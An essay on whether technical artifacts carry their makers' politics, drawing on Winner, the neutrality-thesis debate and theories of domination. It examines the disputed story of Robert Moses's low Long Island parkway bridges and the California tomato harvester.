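# Political properties of technical artifacts and the power of their designers

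## What it means for a machine to carry its makers' politics

Philosophers of technology have long argued that an artifact, such as a bridge, a factory machine, a piece of software or a trained AI model, can help determine who has power over whom. Its makers (the people who commission, design, train or own it) make a decision while building it, and the artifact then carries out that decision, sometimes for decades, without anyone making it again. The decision may be trivial, or it may affect who gets a benefit or who goes to jail. Governments already use software to make decisions about traffic fines, fraud and bail that officials used to make. If one machine governed everyone in a country by the same rules, would anyone there still have a human ruler?

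What it means for a machine to carry its makers' politics depends partly on what they can pass on to it and partly on what is wrong with having a ruler at all. Scholars of technology have mostly studied the first question, and political philosophers the second.

### Winner's two kinds of political artifact

The usual starting point is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner in the journal Daedalus. By politics Winner meant arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within those arrangements. This definition is broad enough to cover a foreman's authority over a shop floor as well as a parliament's over a country. A machine can have politics in this sense without having opinions, as long as it helps to keep some arrangement of power in place.

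Winner described two ways a machine can carry politics. Sometimes its design settles a dispute in a community that an equally feasible design would have settled differently. The famous and much disputed example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which by Winner's account kept buses away from the beaches. Other technologies need, or at least favour, a particular order of authority, whatever their adopters would prefer. The plainest example is the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. Politics that came from a design choice can be removed by changing the design, but people who dislike a hierarchy that the technology needs can only do without the technology. A ruling AI could be political in both ways, since its makers could write particular choices into it, and keeping it running might also take a small group with privileged access, whatever those choices were.

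Winner was arguing against the neutrality thesis, the view that artifacts have no politics or values of their own and that only their users and makers do. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller gives the example that someone can use the same knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis, but it is common elsewhere. Heyndels (2023) gives some examples in *Technology and Neutrality*. Noam Chomsky reportedly likened technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry has written similarly about algorithms.

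*“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, by the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), is the fullest defence of the view that artifacts do not contain values. Pitt reasons that if values were in artifacts, we could find them by looking, and we cannot. A drawing of an overpass shows a clearance height and a depth of roadbed, but nothing on it marks one number as a human value and the other as mere engineering. It is also unclear whose values an object would contain. A university's football stadium may represent prestige to its president and a professional career to the players.

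Miller answers that a value can be present without being easy to spot. High bars that divide a city bench into seats keep homeless people from sleeping on it, but most passers-by never think about them. Under Miller's proposed test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if that function requires certain physical features, and if nothing else would reasonably justify having them. The last condition matters most, and it will cause disputes because a maker can usually name some other reason for the features, such as cost. Heyndels finds Miller's reply to Pitt unconvincing but reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Heyndels argues that describing an artifact only by its physical properties leaves out what makes it an artifact, which is that somebody made it for a purpose. By Pitt's standard, the drawing would not show that the overpass is for carrying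 traffic, either. Heyndels also points out how strong Pitt's claim is. Pitt holds that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample is enough to defeat the claim, even if many hammers are neutral.

Miller and Heyndels seem to have the stronger argument, though the dispute matters less than one might expect, because Pitt's thesis is about values and Winner's is about power. Someone who thinks that the value in the bench belongs entirely to the council that ordered it can still agree that the bench keeps people from lying down when no councillor is there, which is all an embedded choice requires. The neutrality thesis also creates a problem for anyone who wants a machine to rule. If the machine contributes nothing of its own, any authority its decisions have must come from somebody. With a hammer, it is natural to look to the user, but the people ruled by a machine are not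 its users, which leaves those who built it and put it in charge. Heyndels warns that developers can invoke neutrality to escape responsibility for what they make, but in this case the thesis would trace the machine's authority back to them.

### Equality, inferiority and domination

A wise and kind ruler might leave everyone better off, so the objection to having one cannot just be that rulers do harm. Political philosophers have two main accounts of what else could be wrong with such rule.

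Relational equality is the ideal that people relate to one another as equals. Two people with the same income can fall short of it. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, gives an example in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*. A boss has good enough business reasons to fire an employee and good enough reasons to keep him, so firing him would not wrong him. Instead, the boss tells him to wash the boss's car or lose his job. The employee now has an option he would not have had if the boss had simply fired him, yet the boss seems to wrong him. Kolodny traces wrongs of this sort to a claim against inferiority, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A person may be inferior to another by having less power, having less authority (fewer people do what he tells them), or getting less respect and courtesy for no good reason.

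Such differences are not always unjust. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) lists some of what Kolodny calls tempering factors: a flight attendant may give passengers orders only on the plane, and a teacher may tell students what to do only about certain things. It also helps if the subordinate can easily leave. Few of these factors would apply to a ruler of a whole society, human or otherwise.

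The other account is about domination, which means being exposed to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere with one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire people for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. They speak freely only because he allows it, and he could change his mind. Pettit's rough test for whether people have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

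The two complaints often turn up together, and philosophers disagree about which of them explains a given case. Icardi thinks the car-washing order is an ordinary threat. Until the boss spoke, the man could keep his job without washing anything, and afterwards he could not, which would make it a case of domination. But the complaints differ in whom they can be made against. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether you are the equal of Indonesia or of Procter and Gamble, and he keeps to that position in his replies to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025). A machine is not a natural person either, so on his view being subject to one does not by itself make you anyone's inferior.

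"By itself" matters here because Kolodny thinks a person can be inferior to the individuals who make up an organisation. If a family collectively owns a slave, the slave can be inferior to each member of the family. Kolodny applies the same reasoning to governments, and Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, quotes his remark that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". People can also have power over others without giving orders, by shaping the surroundings others live in. Kolodny adds that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks that everyone lives under, they have greater power over the others. That description would fit the makers of a ruling machine fairly well.

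Pettit allows that a collective can dominate people, as a local council would if it were free to discriminate against one neighbourhood. A company that ran a ruling machine could therefore dominate a population even if no employee ranked above anybody. Whether the machine itself could do so depends on whether it is an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This definition does not obviously exclude advanced AI.

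Some philosophers doubt that one needs to find a culprit. Following Dorothea Gädeke, Icardi argues that social norms can leave people systematically disempowered even when nobody can identify an individual who is their superior. Kolodny replies that a caste society, for example, has no single master, but each member of the higher caste still counts as a superior. In a society under a machine, Kolodny would look for people whom the arrangement has left with more power than the rest, while on Gädeke's approach the rules would be at fault even if there were no such people.

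### The claim and the suspicion

These ideas supply an argument for machine rule. Human officials have discretion, the freedom to decide a case within the limits that the rules leave open, and discretion puts some people at the mercy of others. Suppose an impartial AI ruler replaced the officials, meaning a system that makes binding decisions for the whole society and favours none of the people subject to it. No person would then decide another's case. The machine cannot be anyone's superior, so it seems that no one would have a superior. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend a claim of this kind for the administration of law. But people decided what the machine would treat as an offence or as a need, and people can retrain it or switch it off. Its makers may therefore hold over everyone at once the sort of power that officials used to hold over one case at a time, and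 the machine's even-handedness would make that power harder to notice.

### Two senses of impartiality

Part of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "impartial". A machine is impartial among the people it rules if it treats like cases alike and gives no weight to who someone is. It is also impartial between those people and its makers if the makers get no special treatment from it and have no more say over it than anyone else.

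A machine can treat everyone alike and still give its makers power over them. A camera at a junction might fine every driver who crosses on red, rich or poor, and in that respect be fairer than many police officers. But if the company that installed it keeps a share of the fines and also sets the length of the amber light, the company can shorten the amber whenever it wants more money. The camera still treats all drivers alike, but they have no control over the light, and making the camera more accurate would not help them.

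Theories of the rule of law make much the same division. Sparks and Jayaram adopt the political theorist Paul Gowder's idea that general laws, which draw no irrelevant distinctions, prevent hierarchy among citizens. To prevent hierarchy between citizens and officials, the state must use force only under existing rules, explain itself, and hear the other side. Sharp reports a similar split in Kolodny's work between "horizontal" factors, which preserve equality among citizens, and "vertical" ones, which keep people who are subject to the state from being the inferiors of those who run it. As defined, an impartial AI ruler would preserve equality among citizens. If its makers live in the society too, it also could not favour them when applying the existing rules. The definition does not specify who writes those rules or who can change them.

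### Five questions to ask of an artifact

Whether an artifact puts its makers above other people is largely a matter of fact, and the facts differ between artifacts. Five questions cover most of the relevant facts.

1. Who chose the feature, and why? An accident of engineering is a different thing from a policy, even when both do the same harm. A lack of bad motives does not settle the matter, since Heyndels argues that harmful functions which nobody intended can also make a technology value-laden. But motive and knowledge affect who has to answer for it. On Pettit's account an agent has to be aware of its power to interfere in order to dominate anyone, so makers who have no idea what their system can do to people would not, strictly, be dominating them.

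2. Does the object produce the effect by itself? Makers may intend one thing and the artifact may do another. The bars on a bench work with nobody standing by. A computer's recommendation that an official is free to ignore does not work in that way, and some of the power then lies with the official, or with whoever wrote the law that tells the official to follow it.

3. Can the people affected see the choice? Miller thinks that values in technology are so effective largely because people seldom notice them; an open political decision to keep a group out of a place would probably meet opposition. Secrecy also makes trouble for the theories. Pettit says that a person can suffer domination without knowing it. Subordination, his word for Kolodny's inferiority, has to register with the people involved, at least as he reads Kolodny. If that reading is right, makers who hid their power perfectly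 might dominate everyone and yet be nobody's superior, which is a good reason for keeping both complaints in view.

4. Can they contest it? A person can contest a decision only by taking it to someone who is able to change it, so a complaints form that nobody with authority reads does not count. Sparks and Jayaram describe a bank whose lending algorithm rests on reasons that not everyone could accept, and whose customers can neither choose the bank's officials nor challenge the result. They conclude that such an algorithm simply transmits the will of its creators. It also matters what people can challenge. Someone may be able to get a mistake in her own file corrected and still have no way of disputing the rule that the machine applied to her.

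5. Does it bind the makers too? The thought that those who make the law should live under it goes back to Aristotle's picture of citizens who rule and obey in turn, and the hope is that lawmakers will be less harsh if they may find themselves on the receiving end. In practice that happens less often than the theory suggests. Sparks and Jayaram observe that judges and administrators mostly decide about people much less fortunate than themselves, in circumstances that they are unlikely ever to share. A rule about welfare claims can apply to everyone and still never touch the people who wrote it. And if the makers can alter the machine once its decisions begin to go against them, it does not really bind them at all.

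## The low bridges of Long Island

In the 1920s Robert Moses, who ran the state parks on Long Island, built landscaped roads called parkways to take motorists from New York City to the beaches. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner counted about two hundred low overpasses above the parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Buses were twelve feet tall, and Winner wrote that Moses had made the overpasses low to keep buses off the parkways. Upper- and middle-class white families owned cars and could drive to Jones Beach, the large public park that Moses opened in 1929. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly relied on public transport, so it was harder for them to get there. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the Long Island Rail Road to the beach.

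The example suits Winner's argument because the exclusion does not depend on anyone misusing the bridges. A bridge can carry traffic over a parkway as usual and still block every bus underneath. It continues to do so after its builder has died and his allies have left office. If the story is true, the bridges are an almost pure example of an embedded choice, since one man's decision has had its effect ever since he made it. Scholars have since disputed almost every part of the story.

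### Caro's two witnesses

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro had it from two people. One was Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses and former chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission, who said Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post looked into the story in *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2021). Shapiro, who died in 1972, gave Caro a hundred hours of interviews on the understanding that nothing would appear while he was alive. Caro's endnotes list nobody else as a source for the order.

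The other witness was Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island. While driving along a parkway, he noticed that a bridge looked low. He measured the next one with his arm, then left the road, bought a yardstick and measured another. It stood eleven feet above the curb, when he would have expected fourteen. He concluded that Moses had built the bridges to keep buses out, but he inferred this from their height, not from anything Moses said. The claim about Moses's intention therefore rests on what one retired engineer remembered more than forty years later.

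Shapiro was a fairly good witness. His story discredited only his own side, himself included, and he did not want it in print during his lifetime. In 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #10*, a podcast episode about the book, Elliott Kalan describes him as reminiscing happily about buses that had tried to get through and smashed their roofs. Shapiro also had a sensible explanation for the order, which Caro recalls in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, an interview with Christopher Robbins of Gothamist. By his account, Moses's people first got a law against buses on the parkways, but a later legislature could change a law, and a bridge is very hard to tear down, so Moses built 170 or 180 bridges too low for buses.

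Caro describes other measures against Black visitors. Buses needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups that chartered buses found it very hard to get permits for Jones Beach. The commission kept the pool water icy because Moses believed that Black people disliked the cold. Caro's sources for the permits and the pool were two lawyers who had worked for the mayor, Fiorello La Guardia. There is broader evidence that Moses wanted to keep Black people away from Jones Beach than that he lowered any bridge for that reason.

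In 1967 Caro and his wife, Ina, stood at the main car park at Jones Beach and tallied the visitors by race. They counted almost no Black visitors, and Caro took this as proof of what Moses had done. The tally is good evidence that something kept Black New Yorkers away, but poor evidence that the bridges did, because most people in a car park have come by car and every bridge on the parkway was high enough for cars.

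### Joerges's rebuttal

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges became suspicious of the story after seeing other scholars repeat it. A former student assistant of his had published a version in a leading German journal with details that do not appear in Winner: Moses was an architect, the bridges dated from the 1930s, and the parkways were Autobahnen that offered the only way to the beach. Joerges (1999), *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, goes back to Caro and argues that Winner's original version is also flawed.

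Joerges's best point is that trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles were illegal on parkways all over the United States. Timothy Davis, who studies American scenic roads, told Joerges that the ban went back to the nineteenth century, when designers thought of a parkway as a long, thin park with a carriage drive through it and kept heavy wagons out. Joerges knew of one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which opened to buses after a long and heated argument. He concludes that Moses "could hardly have let buses on his parkways" even if he had wanted to.

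This refutes the idea that Moses broke a general rule by shutting buses out. It is weaker evidence against Shapiro's explanation, which assumed the ban and concerned what might happen if somebody repealed it.

Joerges also points out that there were other ways to reach the shore. By his account, a railway had linked Manhattan with Long Island since 1877, and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Kessler adds a 1937 bus schedule to Jones Beach and a state publicity photograph of buses parked in front of its water tower. This evidence shows that people could reach the beach without a car, which is consistent with Caro's account. He wrote that buses had to take the local roads, which made the trip discouragingly long. The railway did not go to the beach itself because Moses had vetoed the branch line. Joerges does not deny the veto, but he doubts that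 it shows prejudice.

Another explanation for the bridges' height is cost. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been expensive, and unnecessary because transport on the Island was already good. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, told Kessler that Caro was wrong. He said that Arnold Vollmer, whom he describes as the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had attributed the height to cost. Vollmer's testimony is second-hand, and it contradicts another insider's account. But the two could both be right, since a builder may have welcomed low bridges both for saving money and for keeping buses out.

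Joerges finally argues that nobody has found a source for the intention earlier than Caro's interviews, and that "one might as well assume" there never was one. That goes too far, because people who give such orders do not usually put them in a memo, so we would expect roughly the same lack of a memo whether or not Moses gave the order. There is earlier evidence about his general aims. In a 1945 speech, which Caro quotes, Moses told the Nassau County bar association to work out "what sort of people you want to attract into Nassau County", including their income levels. But he said this almost twenty years after the first bridges went up, and the passage is about whom to attract, not about buses.

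Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist", meaning someone whose policies left racial inequalities as they were, but maintains that he never pursued an explicitly racist scheme. That last claim is wrong if the two lawyers told Caro the truth about the bus permits. Joerges thinks the better explanation of the bridges is aesthetic. Moses took care to fit each one into its surroundings, as part of an artful version of nature for city people in cars. This accounts well for the stone facing and the variety of shapes, but it is less clear why the bridges had to be low.

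### Can anyone settle it?

In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, the sociologists Woolgar and Cooper (1999) argued that Joerges had repeated Winner's mistake by writing as though scholars could establish what Moses really intended. In their view the story is a kind of urban legend, "essentially inconcludeable", which changes as people retell it and which debunking can never settle. The bridges in Winner's account, they wrote, are themselves artifacts, which Winner designed to block the argument that the effects of a technology are open to interpretation.

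Joerges answered in *Scams cannot be busted* that they had misread him. He said he objected to the careless use of parables in teaching and to Winner's general theory, which he considered doubtful for any artifact, and that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument. That is hard to reconcile with his first article, whose abstract calls the story "counterfactual". He also denied that the story was an urban legend, because legends have no known author and no documents behind them, whereas anyone can trace this story to Winner and Caro. He predicted that scholars would cite it less and less. The story was still circulating outside academic journals in November 2021, when Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, repeated a version of it at the White House.

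Historians of technology have disagreed about the exchange. According to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, some readers thought that Woolgar and Cooper had failed in their duty as researchers to either resolve the question or keep quiet about it. Others thought they were helpful for understanding how rarely scholars find conclusive evidence.

Woolgar and Cooper were right that the evidence available in 1999 did not settle the question. They were less convincing in treating it as impossible to settle in principle. Either Moses told Shapiro to keep the bridges too low for buses or he did not, and a letter in the commission's files could come close to showing which. Even without a letter, a person could gather useful evidence by measuring the bridges.

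### Campanella's measurements

In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, says he had long doubted the story. He had no illusions about Moses, who once complained of "scum floating up from Puerto Rico". But Moses had also given Harlem a magnificent public pool. Campanella also found that Caro was wrong about another beach, Jacob Riis Park in the Rockaways. Moses's site plan for it included bus drop-off areas, and old photographs show buses using them.

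Campanella then compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on three slightly older parkways north of the city. Moses's bridges should be unusually low if Shapiro's story is true, and about as high as the others if Moses merely followed the custom of the time. Braverman (2017) quotes the results at length in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. Campanella recorded clearances only for arched bridges with stone or brick facing that were already standing or under construction when Moses began work. On the Southern State, he used the twenty original bridges between the Queens border and the Wantagh Parkway, the stretch that people used to reach Jones Beach.

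| Parkway | Bridges | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Southern State (Moses), eastbound | 20 | 2.73 m (9 ft 0 in) |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m (9 ft 8 in) |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m (10 ft 1 in) |
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m (10 ft 3 in) |

The twenty older bridges have an average clearance of about 3.05 metres, roughly a foot more than Moses's. Four of Moses's bridges have less than eight feet of clearance, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella changed his mind and decided Shapiro had been right. He told Kessler that the northern parkways had set most of the standards for American parkway design and that the Southern State departed from them substantially.

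This is evidence for Shapiro's account. He described a deliberate departure from usual practice, and the clearances did turn out to be unusual, which would be something of a coincidence if he had invented or misremembered the order. Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner now looks false, at least on clearances.

The measurements don't prove a motive, though. A builder who wanted to save money would also make his bridges lower than the ones he was copying, so the measurements are evidence against custom as an explanation but hardly against cost. Better evidence might come from the parkways Moses built to places other than the beach, where he would have had less reason to worry about buses, or from any estimates the commission made of what an extra foot would have cost.

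Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, raised a different difficulty with Kessler: the extra foot may have made no practical difference. He did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s, but he put today's at about 9 feet 10 inches. A bus of that height would not fit under the average bridge on the Bronx River Parkway either, and it would clear the average on the other two by only three to five inches. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner says, the average bridge on all four parkways was too low for them, and someone who wanted to stop buses could have copied the northern designs. An average also overstates how tall a bus can use a route, because the bus has to fit under the lowest bridge.

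The arches complicate this further, since an arch is higher in the middle. Kalan notes that Caro knew buses could pass in the centre lanes. Caro argued that no manager would run a regular service on a road with only one usable lane for buses in each direction, because a single breakdown would wreck the timetable. Lowering the curb end of an arch might therefore be an effective way to keep out bus lines without stopping every bus. Checking whether the extra foot did so would require the heights of the buses that companies were running in 1927.

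Even a complete set of bus heights could only help show whether Moses meant to stop buses, not why. Campanella himself thinks the general ban on commercial vehicles was meant to protect the look of the parkways and "had nothing to do with racial discrimination". It seems more likely than not that Moses wanted his bridges too low for buses, but it is much less certain that he would have built them higher if he had not been prejudiced.

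### What the concrete added to the law

Even if Moses did intend all of it, Joerges would deny that the power lay in the bridges' physical form. His argument borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's work on the power of words. When a judge pronounces a sentence, somebody goes to prison, but nobody does when an actor says the same words on stage, because the power comes from the judge's office. Joerges thinks that buildings and machines also get their power from what he calls their authorization, the accepted rules about who owns a place, who may use it and who is entitled to speak for it. These rules can change completely while the object stays the same. He holds that one can only rarely trace a constraint to the form of a building, and then only in trivial ways.

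The history of the parkways has better evidence for this than Joerges used. In *Path Dependence*, a paper on the law of urban highways, Ein Habar (2023) notes a detail from Caro that New York's highway law let the supervisors of each county veto a highway's location. Lawmakers wrote it before parkways existed, so it did not mention them, and nobody in the counties could veto one. The statute's wording determined who could stop Moses, regardless of the road's shape. Permits are another example, because a bus that reached Jones Beach by local roads still needed the commission's permission to enter. By Caro's account, officials used their discretion against Black groups. A low bridge stops a church group's bus and a luxury coach alike, so if Caro is right about the permits, officials did the sorting by race.

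The legal ban on buses seems at first to settle the argument in Joerges's favour. If the law already kept buses off the parkway, the low bridges had almost no additional effect on an ordinary day in 1930. They would matter only if a driver ignored or did not know the law, or if the law changed.

Drivers sometimes do not know about the ban. On 8 April 2018, a bus carrying students home from spring break hit a low overpass on the Southern State Parkway, seriously injuring six people and causing lesser injuries to 37. A police major said that the driver evidently did not know about the parkway system. The ban was in force but did not keep the bus off the road, and the bridge stopped it. Joerges remarks in passing that anyone who disputes the effect of a wall will come away with a bleeding head, then plays with possible interpretations of the word "wall". But the bridge's effect on the bus does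 not seem to have depended on how anyone interpreted it.

Shapiro said Moses was worried that the law would change, and Joerges's own exception shows that the worry was reasonable. Bus operators who wanted to use the Mount Vernon parkway argued that it followed the route of an old horse-drawn trolley, and tourists who came to Washington by train or plane needed a way to get to George Washington's home. The operators won permission to use the parkway. If they had won the same permission on Long Island, the low stone arches would still have blocked their buses.

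Legislators who wanted buses on the parkways would have needed money to raise many bridges, whereas they could have lifted a legal ban with a vote alone. According to the Federal Highway Administration, when the US government adopted a clearance of sixteen feet in about 1960, it applied the new standard to bridges still under design or construction. For several years there was "no decision" about those already standing. In Michigan, workers used hydraulic jacks to lift the half-finished deck of one bridge, at an additional cost of $18,000. At that price, raising 170 bridges would have cost about $3 million, and an old masonry arch would presumably have been much harder to alter than an unfinished deck. Neither Joerges nor Kessler mentions anyone who tried, so we can only guess how much the bridges discouraged people from asking.

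Winner also claims that people do not notice concrete, because we assume the details of roads and bridges are innocent and seldom think twice about them. Koppelman's story supports this, since he planned the region for a living and still came upon the low bridges by chance. But the contrast with law is limited. The ban applied to commercial vehicles and did not mention race, so somebody who read the statute would have learned no more about its effect on Black New Yorkers than somebody who drove under the bridge. The bigger difference is in what people can do once they have noticed. A legislature can amend a statute, and the operators at Mount Vernon knew whom to lobby. On Long Island, the same people could have changed the law, but the low bridges would still have been there.

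The bridges' effects were less permanent than Winner's account suggests. The podcast's presenters mention that some of the later overpasses are a little taller. More importantly, a low bridge keeps poor people out only as long as they travel in tall vehicles. Davis told Joerges that by the 1920s working-class buyers could already afford cheap new and second-hand cars. Families that bought one could drive under the bridges, so the bridges' social effect could shrink without any change in their height.

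The French sociologist Bruno Latour made this sort of point about an automatic door closer, in an essay that Joerges discusses. A stiff door closer discriminates against small children, very old people and anyone carrying packages. People who carry packages are mostly in badly paid jobs, but a millionaire with his arms full would have the same trouble. Latour thinks the power of a thing lies in how people have combined it with other things, and the designer's intention hardly interests him. His example also shows the risk of inferring intentions from designs. The door is hard on furniture movers too, but nobody concludes that its inventor disliked them. Koppelman inferred a motive from the height of a bridge. He may well have been right, but if so it was because he already knew something about Moses.

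Joerges's thesis is too strong as he states it. The form of the bridges determined which vehicles could get through, and would have done so regardless of the law. But who rode in those vehicles depended on wages, car prices, railway vetoes and permits, most of which were matters of authorization or money.

### Whether the politics can be in the bridge

The bridges' effects don't settle whether the politics was in them or only in Moses. Joseph Pitt, who uses the drawing of an overpass as the main example in his defence of the neutrality thesis, holds that nine feet is only a clearance and that the wish to keep buses out belonged to a person. The Long Island case gives his view some support. If a bridge on the Bronx River Parkway and one on the Southern State had exactly the same clearance and stone facing, an engineer measuring them would find no difference. Yet if Shapiro told the truth,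 Moses made the Southern State bridge low to stop buses, while the builders of the other were following custom.

This does not matter on the account that the Dutch philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). They argue that an object embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and its use promotes the value. The first condition concerns the object's history, which may not be visible in the object. Two banknotes may look exactly alike although only one is a forgery, and nobody concludes that being forged is merely an idea in the forger's head.

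Whether the bridges embody exclusion then depends first on whether one believes Shapiro. Exclusion is an odd thing to call a value, but Moses may have valued a beach kept for people with cars. It is unclear whether the bridges meet the second condition, because the ban was already keeping the buses away. One could reply that a lock promotes safety even on nights when no burglar comes. The bridges meet the condition if that kind of protection counts, but they may not if the account requires that they actually changed who reached the beach.

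On the same account, the case that the bridges embody beauty is much firmer. Moses plainly designed them to suit the landscape, Joerges and Campanella both describe the parkways as places for recreation, and driving under a series of stone arches presumably gives people some of the pleasure he intended. The bridges could embody both values. Moses might not even have seen the two as separate, since for the parkways' designers the absence of buses was part of their beauty.

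Boaz Miller's test for embodied values, which the bench with the dividing bars was meant to pass, is harder for the bridges to meet. It requires that nothing except the value would reasonably justify the feature. Cost would reasonably justify a low bridge, and so would custom, at least down to the height of the northern parkways. The bridges would therefore probably fail the test even if Moses had admitted in writing to the motive the story gives him. That looks like a fault in the test, since a feature chosen for a bad reason would fail it whenever the feature also happened to be cheap.

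Van de Poel and Kroes's account has the opposite problem. If Shapiro made up his story, then on their account the bridges do not embody exclusion, even though a family on the bus would have had just as long a trip. This is a reasonable result for a theory of values, but it makes the answer depend on what one man said to another in the 1920s. Politics in Winner's sense is a matter of power, which does not depend on motive in the same way. The park commission controlled the roads, the permits and the height of the bridges. This gave it power over people travelling to the beach, whether Moses kept the bridges low out of prejudice or to save money. Most of those people could not have known his motive, and they could not vote him out because he never held elected office.

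## The tomato harvester and the atomic bomb

The argument over the Long Island bridges has lasted so long partly because it depends on what one man intended. According to Winner, many of the most important political artifacts had political effects that nobody intended. American buses, buildings and pavements kept disabled people out of public life for decades, mostly through designers' neglect. Winner's main example of such an artifact is a machine that harvests tomatoes.

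### A machine and a tomato

In 1949 the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California, Davis, began working on a way to machine-harvest tomatoes for canning and ketchup. Human pickers went through a field three or four times, taking only the ripe fruit each time. The harvester makes a single pass. It cuts the whole plant off at the ground, shakes the fruit loose and carries it on conveyor belts past workers who throw out the bad tomatoes. Cutting destroys the plant, so nearly all the fruit has to be ripe at once. The fruit also has to survive the shaking.

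De la Peña (2013) recounts that ordinary tomatoes burst against the harvester's blades or collapsed in the bins under the weight of the fruit above. Hanna learned to "look at a plant mechanically", which meant putting toughness and shape before flavour. In 1959 the two men finally had a working machine and a tomato to suit it, the thick-skinned, oval VF-145. Winner calls the new varieties hardier, sturdier and less tasty. The people who ate the ketchup had no say in this trade-off, though the sugar and salt probably hid the loss of flavour from them.

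Most growers had little interest in the machine while labour was cheap. Under the Bracero programme, which the US and Mexican governments set up in 1942, Mexican men came to work on American farms for short periods. In the programme's last years they made up 80 to 90 percent of the workers at the peak of California's canning-tomato harvest (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981, *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*). The programme ended in 1964. Machines harvested 3.5 percent of the crop that year, 70 percent in 1966 and practically all of it by 1970.

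The machine was of no use until other people cooperated. Growers sold nearly all their tomatoes under contracts that specified the seed, so the canners had to agree to take the tougher fruit. Disputes over rejected fruit were another obstacle, according to the economist Philip Martin, writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration. A grower might not argue when a canner rejected a 50-pound box, worth about $2 at recent prices, but would probably protest at losing a 12.5-ton truckload worth $1,000. Government-run stations solved the problem by taking random samples from each load.

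### Who gained and who lost

Each harvester cost more than $50,000, and the early models could cover about 100 acres in a season. That is about $500 an acre on 100 acres, roughly what an acre's crop of canning tomatoes sold for in 1964, and $2,500 an acre on 20 acres. Runsten and LeVeen reproduce a 1964 survey in which 65 percent of growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes. Small growers could be driven out of business without anyone intending it, because larger competitors could spread the price of the machine over more land.

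Winner says that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although production rose, and that mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Both figures are uncertain. The 1964 survey lists only 1,072 growers. If that was all of them, the number fell by about 44 percent after 1964, not 85 percent, and most of the growers who left did so before the machine spread. The survey may have covered only some growers, or the counts may differ because many farmers did not plant tomatoes every year. Carlisle-Cummins (2015) writes in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years. All these sources agree that tomato growing became much more concentrated, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

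The figure of 32,000 jobs matches the difference between the 50,000 people who worked in the 1964 harvest and the 18,000 who did so in 1972. But most of the 50,000 were braceros, who would have lost their jobs when the programme ended even without the harvester. The harvester eliminated the jobs that other workers might then have filled, perhaps at better wages. The drop in the number of workers also overstates the loss of work, since the total weeks worked in the harvest season fell by only about 45 percent over those years, while the tonnage grew by half.

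Growers who used the tomato harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated the gross social return on research and development spending at around 1,000 percent, and found that the net return would still have been very good after compensating the displaced workers for their lost wages. Nobody compensated them, because the pickers had no organisation to demand it. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* reports that consumers got lower prices, and that in most cases nobody even identified the losers.

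Winner points out that no one had accused the developers of a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, specifically cleared them of wanting to concentrate the industry. Winner argues instead that "the technological deck" had been stacked long in advance, because research at America's publicly supported agricultural colleges had tended for decades to favour large agricultural businesses. A scientist could therefore choose a sensible problem, solve it honestly and still benefit those businesses. The bias also persisted because no one was responsible for looking for it. *No Hands Touch the Land*, published in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, reports that the university's vice-president for agricultural sciences admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research. Friedland called this "social sleepwalking".

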